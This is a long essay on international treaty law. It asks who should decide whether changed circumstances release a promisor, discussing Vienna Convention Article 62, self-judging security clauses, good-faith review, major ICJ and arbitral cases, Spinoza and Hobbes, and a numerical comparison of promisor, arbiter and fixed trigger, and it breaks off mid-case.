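# Who Judges That Circumstances Have Changed: Self-Judging Clauses, Arbiters and Verifiable Triggers

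## What it means for a promise to yield, and why the judge matters

Some promises bind only while circumstances stay broadly as they were when the promises were made. Treaties, trade agreements and long contracts often contain such a limit, and lawyers have sometimes read one into texts that have none. Somebody then has to decide whether circumstances have changed, and the promisor, the party that made the promise, is seldom a disinterested judge because it stands to gain from release.

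As a running example, suppose a community wants to leave the territory of a dominant power, meaning a promisor that no other party can force to perform. The power promises that the departing community may keep its assets unless a grave threat to common security arises. The community is the promisee, the party that relies on the promise, and it gives up its land and plans its new life around those assets. The grave threat is the trigger, the event that permits release. Release frees the promisor, wholly or for a time, from what it promised. Some years later, a neighbouring state begins to arm. The power announces that a grave threat now exists and sends officials to collect the assets.

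Two questions then arise. First, how grave must a threat be, and whom must it threaten, to release the power from its promise and let it take the assets? Second, who decides that such a threat exists? A careful definition of "grave threat" does little for the community if the power alone applies it, whether the power is dishonest or merely frightened.

### Why a promise might yield at all

A promise that never yields can outlast the circumstances it was made for, even though on paper it would keep the community safest. Binder observes in *Change and the Law of Treaties* that treaties tend to freeze the law when states adopt them, whereas customary law follows what states do, so a treaty is in permanent tension with changing circumstances.

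The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, completed in 1966 by the United Nations' International Law Commission, note in their commentary that a treaty may stay in force so long that a change puts an undue burden on one party. If the other party refuses any revision, and the law allows release only through a new agreement between them, the burdened state may eventually act outside the law. A narrow right of release provides a "safety-valve". It also gives a stubborn party more reason to compromise when its partner can plausibly claim release. The Commission expected few such cases, because most modern treaties run for short terms or allow the parties to leave on notice.

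This argument is about keeping the peace, and it applies most strongly to promisors powerful enough to break free of their promises. Awkwardly, a dominant power therefore benefits from it most. The settlement example suggests a better reason for letting a promise yield. The security at stake is shared, and if the neighbour really is about to invade, holding the power to the letter of its promise may endanger the community and everyone else. But that reason covers only real threats. In its 1967 comments, the United States doubted that even a narrow right was worth having, because it judged that the dangers of the draft article outweighed the advantage of a safety valve.

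Earlier lawyers had explained release as a tacit condition that the parties must have intended. The International Law Commission rejected this as a fiction. Most parties never thought about a change of circumstances, and if a rule depends on unspoken intentions, each side can claim whichever intentions suit it. The Commission preferred an objective legal rule based on equity and justice, with conditions that an outsider could in principle check.

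### The conditions in Article 62

States adopted that rule, almost unchanged, as Article 62 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how treaties begin, operate and end. The article covers a fundamental change of circumstances, which lawyers traditionally call *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus". It is worded negatively: a party may *not* invoke such a change to terminate or leave a treaty unless several conditions are all met. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb, 1969), a study of the drafting, recounts that Venezuela proposed a positive wording at the Vienna conference and withdrew it after strong opposition.

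The International Court of Justice (1997) applied the conditions in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and run a joint system for energy, flood control and navigation. Hungary left most of its share of the works undone, and in May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. Before the Court it pleaded, among other grounds, a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that socialist integration had collapsed, both economies had turned to the market, the project promised less profit, and environmental knowledge and law had developed. Slovakia, which had succeeded Czechoslovakia as a party to the treaty, denied that any of this altered what the parties owed. The Court sided with Slovakia on this point and held that the plea should succeed "only in exceptional cases".

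The change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, so a promisor cannot rely on the failure of something it merely hoped for. In the settlement example, peace along the border would count as such a circumstance, but an alliance that the power expected and never obtained would not.

The change must also be fundamental, a term the drafters never defined precisely. They debated at length whether a government's own change of policy could count. Sir Humphrey Waldock, the Commission's rapporteur on treaties, had proposed to exclude it expressly, and his Italian colleague Ago remarked that there would be no use in concluding a treaty if a new policy were enough to escape it. Others pointed to alliances, which a radical political realignment can make pointless. The Commission omitted the exclusion and relied on the remaining conditions to defeat abusive claims.

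The parties must also not have foreseen the change. The International Court of Justice found that the new environmental knowledge and law were not "completely unforeseen", and that three articles of the 1977 treaty allowed the parties to adapt to them anyway. In the settlement example, the parties wrote a threat to common security into the promise, so they plainly foresaw one, and the power would probably have to rely on that clause instead of the general doctrine. Schwelb shows that the drafters disagreed about how far such a clause displaces the doctrine. Bartoš of Yugoslavia held that parties could not contract out of the doctrine at all, because stronger states would otherwise press weaker ones to sign away any right of release. Waldock answered that parties were always free to make their own arrangements for changes they had foreseen, and the Commission as a whole did not follow Bartoš.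 Bartoš worried about weaker states losing their right of release, but a dominant power that makes the promise and drafts the clause will want to widen its own, and the general doctrine does nothing to stop it.

The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. Hungary's political argument failed on this condition. The Court accepted that the politics of 1977 had mattered to the treaty, but judged them too loosely linked to the treaty's purpose of producing electricity, controlling floods and improving shipping. The power in the settlement example would have to show that it agreed to leave the assets alone *because* the region was at peace.

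Finally, the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Hungary's evidence of lower profits did not meet this test. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, a note on whether states can use Article 62 to escape protections for investors that continue after withdrawal, paraphrases the condition as performance becoming "unduly burdensome", which is looser than the text of the article. An arming neighbour makes it more burdensome for the power to leave the assets where they are, but does not change its obligation to leave them alone. The power might therefore fail on a strict reading of Article 62 even with an army at the border, but succeed fairly often on the paraphrase.

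The words "still to be performed" matter too. In 1961 Britain dropped its objection to a 12-mile fishing zone around Iceland, and Iceland accepted that either side could take a dispute over any wider zone to the International Court of Justice. The Court's *Fisheries Jurisdiction (Judgment)* (1973) records that Britain kept its part of this bargain. In 1971 Iceland's prime minister suggested that his country owed nothing more, because 12-mile limits had won general recognition and Iceland had made a concession for something it would now have anyway. The Court instead treated the benefits Iceland had already received as a reason for it to keep its side. A power that already holds the land the community gave up is in much the same position.

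In two cases, a promisor cannot invoke even a change that passes all these tests. The first is when the treaty establishes a boundary, because the drafters feared that a right of release would cause dangerous friction. The second is when the change results from the promisor's own breach, either of the treaty or of any other international obligation that it owes to another party to the treaty. The International Law Commission regarded this second exception as an application of the general principle that nobody may take advantage of their own wrong, and spelled it out because a series of breaches can cause the change that the promisor then cites. The Court applied the same principle to a related ground, impossibility, when Hungary argued that the dams could no longer be operated jointly. It replied that, if so, the original cause was Hungary's failure to carry out most of its own works.

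"Breach" is narrower than "conduct", and the difference matters to the community. Waldock's first draft would have excluded any change that the promisor had caused or substantially contributed to, by act or omission. According to Schwelb, Bartoš objected that a farming country that industrialises and then wants to leave trade treaties made for a farming country has caused the change but done nothing wrong. The wider exclusion disappeared, and when Pakistan later proposed to exclude changes that a party had brought about deliberately, the Commission hardly discussed the proposal. A power that masses troops on its own side of the border may therefore help to create the threat, breach no obligation to the community, and still rely on the threat afterwards. The community's lawyers would do well to ask for Waldock's wider exclusion in writing.

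Release from a promise need not be permanent. Wherever Article 62 allows a state to terminate a treaty, it also allows the state to suspend it. Necessity, a separate defence, excuses a state only temporarily. The International Court of Justice said in Hungary's case that the treaty may lie dormant while the necessity lasts, but the duty to comply revives when it ends. By the same reasoning, a passing threat would entitle the power to borrow the assets but oblige it to return them when the threat ends.

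The Netherlands complained at Vienna that nobody could know for certain what "fundamental", "essential basis" or "radically" meant. Waldock partly conceded this, quoting an English judge who had thought it almost impossible to frame a rule that would prevent every controversy. Schwelb argued that every legal system uses general terms of this kind, and that the real problem was whether the convention would provide procedures for interpreting and applying them objectively. A speaker in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 834th meeting* (1966) had likewise treated the lack of any provision for adjudication as a defect separate from the wording. Articles 65 and 66 of the convention did eventually provide a procedure of notice, objection and conciliation. But Hungary and Slovakia read the same article on changed circumstances and disagreed about its effect on every fact that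 Hungary raised, and they got an answer because both had agreed to put the question to a court.

### Two errors

A judge of changed circumstances can make two errors. One is opportunistic release, in which the promisor claims release because breaking the promise benefits them, and is released even though no trigger event has occurred. The other is wrongful holding, in which the promise still binds even though the event has occurred.

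If either side decided alone, it would tend to err in its own favor. Some states had argued in past disputes that a treaty could end only with the consent of both parties. The International Law Commission pointed out that this lets the objecting state determine the outcome, just as accepting a bare assertion lets the state claiming changed circumstances determine it. Giving the community a veto would rule out opportunistic release, but it would also keep the assets out of reach even if an enemy had crossed the border.

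Between those extremes, reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose an arbiter scores the evidence of a threat from 0 to 100 and allows release above 50. Real threats score higher on average than false claims, but the scores overlap, since a real enemy may hide its preparations and a power that wants the assets can present a routine exercise as a mobilisation. If the arbiter raises the threshold to 70, it rejects more false claims but also every real threat that scored between 50 and 70. Better evidence can reduce both errors by reducing the overlap. With the same evidence, a stricter arbiter gives the community more protection but is more likely to refuse the power when the threat is real, and a more lenient arbiter does the reverse.

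### Three judges compared

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. In 5% of periods, a genuine change occurs that ought to release the promisor. In another 28.5%, nothing relevant has changed, but the promisor is tempted because it would gain by breaking the promise. In the remaining 66.5%, it has neither a reason nor a wish to leave.

A promisor that judges for itself claims release in both the genuine and the tempted periods, which together make up 33.5% of all periods. Only about 15% of its claims (5 in every 33.5) are genuine. Suppose instead that an independent arbiter hears the same claims and grants 80% of the genuine ones and 10% of the false ones. Alternatively, the parties could replace the judge with a trigger fixed in advance, an observable event that occurs in 60% of the genuine cases and 2% of the tempted ones. The results are percentages of all periods,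 except in the column on shares.

| Who decides | Genuine release | Opportunistic release | Genuine share of releases | Wrongful holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promisor alone | 5% | 28.5% | about 15% | 0% |
| An independent arbiter | 4% | 2.85% | about 58% | 1% |
| A fixed trigger | 3% | 0.57% | about 84% | 2% |

Someone who looked only at the share of releases that are genuine would choose the fixed trigger every time. That ignores the last column. Let one opportunistic release count as one unit of harm and one wrongful holding as *k* units. Over a hundred periods the expected harm is then:

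- 28.5 if the promisor decides alone;
- 2.85 + *k* with the arbiter;
- 0.57 + 2*k* with the fixed trigger.

The trigger does less harm than the arbiter when 0.57 + 2*k* is less than 2.85 + *k*, which means *k* is below 2.28. The arbiter does less harm than the promisor when 2.85 + *k* is less than 28.5, which means *k* is below 25.65. Of the three, the fixed trigger is therefore best if wrongful holding is less than about 2.3 times as bad as opportunistic release, and the arbiter is best if it is between about 2.3 and 26 times as bad. Above that, the promisor should judge for itself, even though about 85% of its claims will be false. A promise with no release would hold wrongly in all of the 5% of cases that are genuine, for a harm of 5*k*, and would beat the trigger only if *k* were below about 0.2.

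The parties are unlikely to agree on *k*, because the community bears the loss from an opportunistic release while the power bears most of the loss from a wrongful holding. A power that fears for its survival may sincerely set *k* at a hundred when the community sets it at one. Choosing the judge therefore partly means choosing between those two values.

Both thresholds also move in proportion to how often temptation arises relative to genuine change, a ratio of 5.7 to 1 here. If temptation arose only as often as genuine change, in 5% of periods, the thresholds would fall to 0.4 and 4.5, and self-judgment would be the best arrangement over a much wider range. The best arrangement therefore depends partly on how often promisors claim release without cause, which is a factual question.

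The arithmetic assumes above all that the promisor obeys the verdict, which a dominant power may not do. It also assumes that the promisor always recognises a genuine change, never makes an honest mistake, and makes false claims equally often whoever the judge is. This last assumption makes self-judgment look better than it should, because a strict arbiter would deter some false claims. It also favours the fixed trigger, because a promisor that knows exactly which event will free it may try to bring that event about. Decisions are treated as free and immediate, but a real arbiter who needed two years could hold the power to its promise through an entire war. Finally, every error of a given kind is assumed to do the same harm, although a seizure that the power can reverse does much less harm than one that permanently scatters the community's property.

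There are five main positions on who should decide:

- **The promisor alone.** A self-judging clause, typically with the words "which it considers necessary", lets the promisor determine whether the trigger event has occurred.
- **The promisor, under good-faith review.** A tribunal checks that the promisor invoked the clause honestly and plausibly, without asking whether its judgment was correct.
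- **An independent arbiter.** A person or body that neither side controls decides afresh whether the event has occurred.
- **A trigger fixed in advance.** The parties tie release to a verifiable event, one that they can prove to an outsider and do not merely know about themselves.
- **Nobody, with a price on release.** The promisor may leave whenever it likes, provided that it pays the promisee for doing so.

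## The case for letting the promisor decide

A government may honestly want to judge for itself, because it usually knows more about a danger than any outsider does. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling on British emergency measures in Northern Ireland, accepted that national authorities' "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment" puts them in a better position than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists. Schill and Briese (2009), in *If the State Considers*, a study of self-judging clauses, quote this ruling but point out that the court was only showing restraint. The human rights convention did not make Britain the judge, so the court could have examined Britain's decision more closely. Under a self-judging clause, the state has a right to that restraint, and a tribunal that overrides the right exceeds its powers.

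The case for self-judgment is stronger when the evidence must stay secret. Suppose the power in the settlement example learns of an invasion plan from an informer in the neighbour's army. It cannot show an arbiter the evidence without risking the informer's life, so it may lose a true claim. In the earlier invented example, the arbiter granted 80% of genuine claims. If secrecy cut this to 40%, the arbiter would wrongly hold the promisor to its promise in 3% of periods instead of 1%, and would do more harm than the fixed trigger whatever the value of *k*. Self-judgment would then be the best arrangement once a wrongful holding was about 14 times as bad as an opportunistic release, instead of about 26 times.

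But better information does not make a promisor more truthful. The power knows better than anyone whether the neighbour is arming, but it also wants the assets, which gives it a reason to lie. Secrecy is a good reason to trust an honest promisor that cannot prove its case, but outsiders cannot tell that promisor from one that is lying.

Unlike an arbiter, a government also answers for its people's survival. An arbiter who wrongly refuses release does not have to live under the invader. Robert Jennings, an English international lawyer whom Schill and Briese quote, wrote in 1958 that a government is "sole trustee" of national security and that an international court can have no useful opinion on it. The idea is much older. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, held that an agreement stops being binding if it begins to lead to the ruin of the state, as Kulaga (2019) recounts in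 *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*. This was a high bar, since Grotius expressly distinguished ruin from mere loss. The trustee argument has a difficulty, however, because the power holds its own people's security in trust. The departing community no longer belongs to that people, and nobody in the power's government answers to it.

The most practical argument is that the promisor might otherwise promise nothing. Schill and Briese describe self-judging clauses as a safety valve that lets states accept binding obligations but keep a way out when their essential interests are at stake. If the power would refuse any promise that an outsider could enforce, the community has to compare a self-judged promise with no promise at all. *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* (2022) uses a United Nations database to count 148 investment agreements since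 2005 that include such a clause. The count does not show how many of those states would have refused to sign without it.

States also do not always exploit the freedom they keep. The New York Convention of 1958 obliges its members to enforce foreign arbitral awards, but lets a country's authorities refuse if they find that enforcement would be contrary to public policy. One critic called this exception the greatest single threat to the use of arbitration in international commerce. According to Schill and Briese, however, refusals are rather rare, and courts in most countries read "public policy" narrowly because they value cross-border enforcement. This is encouraging, but the judge in these cases is generally a domestic court that gains nothing by refusing, whereas the power in the settlement example would collect the assets itself.

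### Spinoza and Hobbes

Baruch Spinoza defended an uncompromising version of this view in his *Political Treatise*, published posthumously in 1677. He thought that states relate to one another as individuals would without a government. A state makes a treaty because it fears a loss or hopes for a gain, and either state may leave once its own fear or hope is gone. Leaving is not treachery, because both sides had this freedom from the start and each knew that the other had it. Spinoza thought that a state that complains of betrayal should blame its own folly in trusting its safety to another state, whose highest law is the welfare of its own people.

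Spinoza also left this judgment to the ruler, who must break a promise that later proves, or merely seems, harmful to the ruler's subjects. He compared this to a man who agrees to look after someone's money and then learns, or comes to believe, that it is stolen. The man's belief is enough to free him from the agreement. On Spinoza's reading, Scripture teaches people to keep their promises in general but leaves the exceptions to each person's judgment.

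On this account a treaty adds very little to the motives that produced it. Kulaga quotes Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge of the International Court of Justice, who complained in 1933 that people from Spinoza onwards had treated changed circumstances as proof that states are independent of law. Spinoza's defence of the promisor also relies on both sides being equally free to leave. That may be true of two allies with their own armies, but the community in the settlement example has already given up its land and has nothing left to withdraw.

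Thomas Hobbes took a more qualified position in *Leviathan* (1651). He considered two people who agree to an exchange in which each will perform later, with no common power to compel them. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and may be handing an advantage to an enemy. Hobbes therefore held that any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void. A common power would remove the ground for suspicion, and the covenant would then bind. Sovereigns have no common power above them, and Hobbes used their armed watchfulness towards one another to illustrate life without government.

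But Hobbes required the fear to come from something that happened after the covenant, such as a new act or another sign that the other side will not perform. A fear that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse them from keeping the promise. He applied this to treaties, arguing that a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. The neighbour's long-standing hostility would therefore not release the power in the settlement example, though a new army on the border might. Hobbes meant fear of the other party to the covenant, however, so using his argument to cover even the new army stretches it.

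Hobbes also confined his doubts to covenants that neither side has yet performed. Once one side has done its part, he argued, it is reasonable for the other to do the same, and the community did its part when it left. Hobbes therefore gives the power much less help than Spinoza does, at least in theory. His limit restricts what may count as a reason for release, but without a common power, only the parties can judge whether the fear is new or reasonable.

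### Three forms of self-judgment

Treaty drafters give the decision to the promisor in three ways. In *implicit* self-judgment, the text does not name a judge, and the state argues that the subject is too sensitive for anyone else to decide. The settlement example takes this form, with its promise that the community keeps its assets "unless a grave threat to common security arises". The argument rarely succeeds now. A 1956 treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that these words did not let the party itself decide what was necessary. Argentina later claimed implicit self-judgment under a similar clause, after foreign investors sued it over its response to the economic crisis of 2001 and 2002. The tribunals rejected the claim, and one of them reasoned that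 states that want such a right write it expressly into the treaty.

In *explicit* self-judgment, the text leaves the decision to the promisor with a phrase such as "if the state considers", "in the opinion of" or "as determined by". The standard example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the rules of postwar trade. It allows a party to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The article also lets a party withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to those interests, which would cover information about the power's informer.

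The position of "considers" in a clause affects how much is left to the promisor's judgment. Article XXI lists the settings in which a party may act, including "time of war or other emergency in international relations". Schill and Briese argue that in a similar clause of the North American Free Trade Agreement, "considers" covers whether a measure is necessary, and perhaps which security interests are essential, but not whether there is a war, which a tribunal can decide for itself. The power in the settlement example might therefore promise to leave the assets alone except for measures "which it considers necessary in time of war", and an outsider could at least check whether there was a war. If it promised to leave them alone "unless it considers that a grave threat exists", the power itself would decide whether there was a threat.

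A *reinforced* self-judging clause also dictates the tribunal's conclusion. The 2006 trade agreement between Peru and the United States adds a footnote to an ordinary "considers necessary" clause. The footnote provides that if a party invokes the clause in arbitration, "the tribunal or panel hearing the matter shall find that the exception applies". India achieves the same result with annexes and exchanges of letters. Its 2018 investment treaty with Belarus makes a party's security decision "non-justiciable", so no tribunal may review it, even in proceedings about damages or compensation. If the settlement promise had such a footnote, the community could take the power before an arbiter, but the arbiter would have to rule for the power once the power mentioned a threat.

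### How the wording developed

Governments first used explicit self-judging clauses to keep disputes away from arbitrators. In 1890 Guatemala and El Salvador agreed to arbitrate their disputes, except any that threatened a country's autonomy and independence "in the opinion of one only of the nations" involved. They probably took the idea from a conference of American republics in Washington, where delegates had just drafted a general arbitration treaty with a similar exception.

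After the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states concluded dozens of arbitration treaties within a few years. These treaties usually excluded disputes that touched the states' honour, independence or "vital interests". Britain and France used such a formula in 1903, and it became the model for more than a hundred later clauses, according to research that Schill and Briese cite. Some treaties expressly let each state decide whether a dispute fell within the exclusion. Many left this unstated, but lawyers widely assumed that each state would decide for itself, and the scholar Robert Wilson still presumed this in 1929.

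A state that invoked one of these exceptions avoided arbitration but was still bound by the underlying obligation. If it refused to arbitrate a debt, it still owed the money. The best-known clause of this kind worked the same way. In 1946 the United States accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so other states accepting the same obligation could sue it there. But it excluded matters essentially within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America". Lawyers call the quoted words the Connally Amendment, and one contemporary commentator described them as a veto over the Court's jurisdiction. Ten other states adopted similar reservations.

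GATT's drafters applied the technique to the obligation itself. A state that successfully invokes Article XXI avoids a hearing, and the rest of the agreement no longer prevents it from acting. During the drafting, the Dutch delegate complained that the exception was vague. The Norwegian chairman, Erik Colban, answered that the atmosphere inside the planned trade organisation would be the only effective guarantee against abuse. In other words, he relied on the members' opinion of one another, rather than a judge, to prevent abuse.

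Since then, states have tended to write stronger clauses after courts claimed a larger say. After the 1986 ruling on Nicaragua, the United States made "considers necessary" a standard feature of its investment treaties, and Canada, Japan and Turkey were among those that adopted similar language. In a letter about the American treaty with Azerbaijan, which *Self-Judging Security Exception Clause as a Kind of Carte Blanche* quotes, the State Department called security measures "self-judging in nature" but still said that each party would expect the other to act in good faith. Then, in May 2005, a tribunal rejected Argentina's claim to judge for itself, and within a year the United States and Peru had signed the agreement with the reinforcing footnote. Agreements with Colombia, Panama and South Korea soon followed. The timing suggests a reaction to the tribunals, though it does not prove one.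 Other states have instead added limits, such as a ban on invoking the exception arbitrarily.

### Leaving when "supreme interests" are in danger

A few treaties let a state leave altogether on its own judgment. The leading example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968), in which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons. Article X gives each party a right to withdraw if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its country's supreme interests.

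The departing state therefore makes the decision without needing anyone's approval. It must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council. The notice must name the extraordinary events that the state "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests", but the article does not require the state to prove them.

Schill and Briese find only one possible legal restriction in this text. The state decides whether events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but perhaps not what kind of interest counts as supreme. The events must also relate to the treaty's subject matter, and other states can dispute whether they do, as Britain, Russia and the United States did when North Korea gave notice in 1993. Schill and Briese conclude that the real restraints are political: the state has to give reasons, other states can examine them, and the Security Council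 can press the state to stay.

The 1972 US-Soviet treaty on ballistic missile defences used nearly the same formula, with six months' notice. A notice period protects the other side even if no judge reviews the reasons for withdrawal. In the settlement example, three months would give the community time to move whatever it could, look for allies and publicly answer the power's account of the threat. The delay also risks wrongful holding, because an invader may need only three weeks.

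### A return to "vital interests"

When a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may try to read one into the general law on changed circumstances. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, jurists such as Georg Jellinek and Erich Kaufmann taught that a state could end a treaty if keeping it meant sacrificing the state's self-preservation or vital development. The International Law Commission meant to replace this theory with the objective conditions of Article 62. Kulaga argues that the theory is coming back.

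Kulaga's most striking evidence comes from the British debate on leaving the European Union. In March 2019 the Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, told Parliament that a sovereign state may withdraw from a treaty that is "no longer compatible with its fundamental interests", and equated this with a fundamental change of circumstances. Kulaga finds similar reasoning in a 2017 Danish law that allows the government to stop following European asylum procedures during a large influx. Its sponsors argued that states conclude every treaty on the condition that performance will not seriously threaten their existence or welfare. He also cites Russia, which suspended a plutonium agreement with the United States in 2016 and blamed American hostility.

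Three examples are only a modest revival. Kulaga himself warns against reading too much into Cox's remarks, which were part of a domestic political argument. He also discusses the American withdrawal from the missile treaty in 2001, but thinks it relied on the treaty's own exit clause. Ecuador's Constitutional Court held in 2010 that a new constitution was a fundamental change of circumstances that justified ending an investment treaty with Chile, but in 2017 the president used the treaty's withdrawal clause instead. Governments seem to prefer using the argument to support an exit they can justify in some other way.

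Kulaga objects to the vital interests theory mainly when it lets each state define those interests. An objective version could make release from a treaty harder, because very few changes really endanger a state's existence. The Byelorussian delegation at the Vienna conference wanted to use vital interests in this restrictive way. But if the state decides what is vital, its judgment also settles whether the change was fundamental and whether the old circumstances were essential to the treaty, so the other conditions in Article 62 lose their force. Kulaga adds that states no longer need such a right. In 1944 the English jurist James Brierly traced it to the insecurity of a world in which every state had to defend itself. Kulaga thinks the United Nations system of collective security has weakened that excuse, though a state that doubts whether the Security Council would come to its aid is unlikely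 to agree.

### Is it still a promise?

A promisor that alone decides when its promise binds may not have promised anything. In the invented example, such a promisor keeps its promise in 66.5% of periods, which are exactly the periods when it had no wish to break the promise. Unless the promisor loses something by falsely claiming that circumstances have changed, the promise never changes what the promisor does.

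Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, made the legal version of this objection when the International Court of Justice heard a dispute between France and Norway. French citizens held Norwegian bonds and wanted payment in gold, which Norwegian legislation had suspended. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except for matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway could invoke France's exception because acceptance of jurisdiction is reciprocal. The Court declined to hear the case on that basis and did not examine the exception's validity, since neither side had challenged it.

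Lauterpacht agreed that the Court could not hear the case, but because he thought the exception made France's whole acceptance void. One of his grounds applied only to the Court, whose Statute requires the judges to settle any dispute about their own jurisdiction. Some lawyers replied that the judges still do this when they accept the government's view. Lauterpacht called this argument verbal, because the government decides and the Court merely registers the decision. He wrote that states may accept as little jurisdiction as they like, but that the Court must determine whether a dispute falls within what they have accepted.

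Lauterpacht's other ground applies to promises in general. France had accepted an obligation only to the extent that France itself considered it had. "This means that it has undertaken no obligation," he wrote, and he called the document a declaration of "political principle and purpose". He regarded this as a general principle of law, and cited a French treatise on contracts according to which an agreement has no legal character if one party is free to determine what it owes.

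The objection is strongest when the exception could cover the whole promise. Lauterpacht himself stressed that France's reservation might cover almost any dispute. A trade agreement with a self-judged exception for wartime still binds in peacetime, so its parties have promised something. Schill and Briese add that France wrote its reservation alone, whereas both sides agree to a treaty clause and can refuse one they think too wide. These replies give less support to the power in the settlement example. The community did agree to the wording, but if the power alone decides whether a grave threat exists, it can remove the protection from every asset with a single announcement.

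Defenders of self-judgment can also say that a promisor who must *judge* that a threat exists has promised more than one who may leave at will. If the power honestly believes that there is no threat, it has a moral obligation to leave the assets alone. Whether it also has a legal obligation depends on whether anyone can check its honesty, and tribunals have since claimed the right to do so unless the wording is reinforced.

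Even where no tribunal can review its decision, a promisor may have other reasons not to abuse its freedom, such as reciprocity. Norway defeated France by invoking France's own exception, and any state could have done the same to the United States. *The Norwegian Loans Case* (1960), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, warned that as long as the American reservation remained, the United States had no hope of successfully using the Court's compulsory jurisdiction against other countries, which was a serious obstacle to protecting American investments abroad.

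Concern for reputation is another restraint. Norway raised France's exception only as a last resort and then barely mentioned it again. Lauterpacht's explanation was that a government is reluctant to rely mainly on an objection whose success depends on "the bare assertion of the will of that Government". Hobbes had written more broadly in *Leviathan* that someone who openly thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can expect to find new ones only through their mistake. If concern for reputation deterred half of all false claims, whoever the judge was, self-judgment in the invented example would be better than arbitration once a wrongful holding was about 13 times as bad as an opportunistic release, instead of 26.

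Neither reciprocity nor reputation protects the community much. Reciprocity works only if the promisee has something to withhold, and the community has already handed over its land. Reputation restrains the power only if it still needs the trust of other states or communities, and if they can tell a false claim of changed circumstances from a true one. They can't do so when the evidence is secret, yet the best argument for letting the power decide was that its evidence may be secret.

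## The case for reviewing the promisor's good faith

Good-faith review is a compromise that leaves the judgment with the promisor and lets a tribunal check only that it is honest and plausible. Suppose the power in the settlement example takes the community's trucks because it expects an invasion. An independent arbiter would ask whether an invasion was likely and whether the army needed the trucks. A tribunal that reviews only good faith would ask whether a government could honestly have believed both things, so the power could win even if it was mistaken.

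Schill and Briese argue that a self-judging clause affects how closely a tribunal examines the state's decision but does not remove the tribunal's jurisdiction. The community can still sue, and the power must give reasons for its decision.

### Two legal grounds

The Vienna Convention obliges states to perform and interpret every treaty in good faith (Articles 26 and 31). A self-judging clause is part of the treaty, so the same duties apply when a state invokes it. A power that uses its security clause only to take back what it conceded in the settlement defeats the purpose of the promise and breaches the duty of good faith, even if the clause lets it judge for itself.

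The other ground comes from domestic administrative law. Courts generally respect the decisions that legislatures leave to officials, but they will set a decision aside if the official used the power for a purpose the legislature never intended. French lawyers call this misuse of power *détournement de pouvoir*. For example, a mayor who has the power to close streets for public safety may not use it to ruin a rival's shop. Schill and Briese propose that international tribunals borrow this approach. They favour mainly procedural limits, which would let a tribunal catch abuse without weighing the state's national interest against the interests of other states.

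The analogy is imperfect because a domestic court can usually make the mayor produce her files, whereas Article XXI of GATT lets a state withhold security information. An international tribunal generally has to infer a government's purpose from what the government did.

### How courts came to accept it

Jurists and governments argued for a good-faith limit long before any court applied one. In the Norwegian bonds case of 1957, Norway relied on France's self-judging exception but conceded that a government could abuse it. Norway said the Court could act if a government called a dispute domestic when it was manifestly international.

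The United States argued both sides of this question in a single case. In 1955 Bulgarian forces shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans aboard. The United States sued Bulgaria, which invoked America's own reservation. The United States first argued that no state could use the reservation arbitrarily or in bad faith. In 1960 it withdrew the argument and the case, telling the Court that no tribunal could review a determination made under the reservation, however arbitrary. If the original argument had succeeded, the Court could have reviewed American determinations too.

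The International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua's case against the United States established that a treaty must expressly give a state the right to judge for itself whether an exception applies. The Court reasoned that Article XXI of GATT already contained the words "which it considers necessary", and that the security exception in the two countries' 1956 treaty did not. It therefore decided for itself whether the American measures were necessary, and ruled against the United States, which did not comply. The ruling left open what a court should do when a treaty does contain those words, and its reasoning could suggest that no court may then review the state's judgment.

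The tribunals that rejected Argentina's claim to judge its own economic crisis followed the same reasoning. One of them ruled in 2005 on a complaint by CMS, an American gas company, under Argentina's 1991 investment treaty with the United States. Ma (2019), in *International Investment and National Security Review*, says the tribunal then carried out a substantive review, asking whether Argentina's measures were the *only way* to protect its interests and finding that they were not. A later tribunal, hearing a claim by the insurer Continental Casualty, applied a more lenient test and asked whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative, whereas good-faith review leaves both questions to the state.

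Argentina later narrowed its position. It cited references to good faith in American negotiating records, and accepted that a tribunal might review whether Argentina had judged in good faith. In 2006 the tribunal in a claim by LG&E, another American energy company, still found that the clause was not self-judging. It noted that the United States had adopted its policy of treating such clauses as self-judging only in 1992, after signing the treaty with Argentina. But it added that even if the clause had been self-judging, Argentina's decision would have been subject to good-faith review. This remark did not affect the outcome, so it had little weight as precedent.

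Two years later, the International Court of Justice included the same point in a ruling, *Djibouti v. France*. Bernard Borrel, a French official on secondment to Djibouti's justice ministry, died there in 1995. Djibouti concluded that he had killed himself, but a French investigation found links to senior Djiboutian officials. Djibouti reopened its inquiry in 2004 and asked France for the file under a 1986 treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters. The French investigating judge refused. The treaty allowed a state to refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests.

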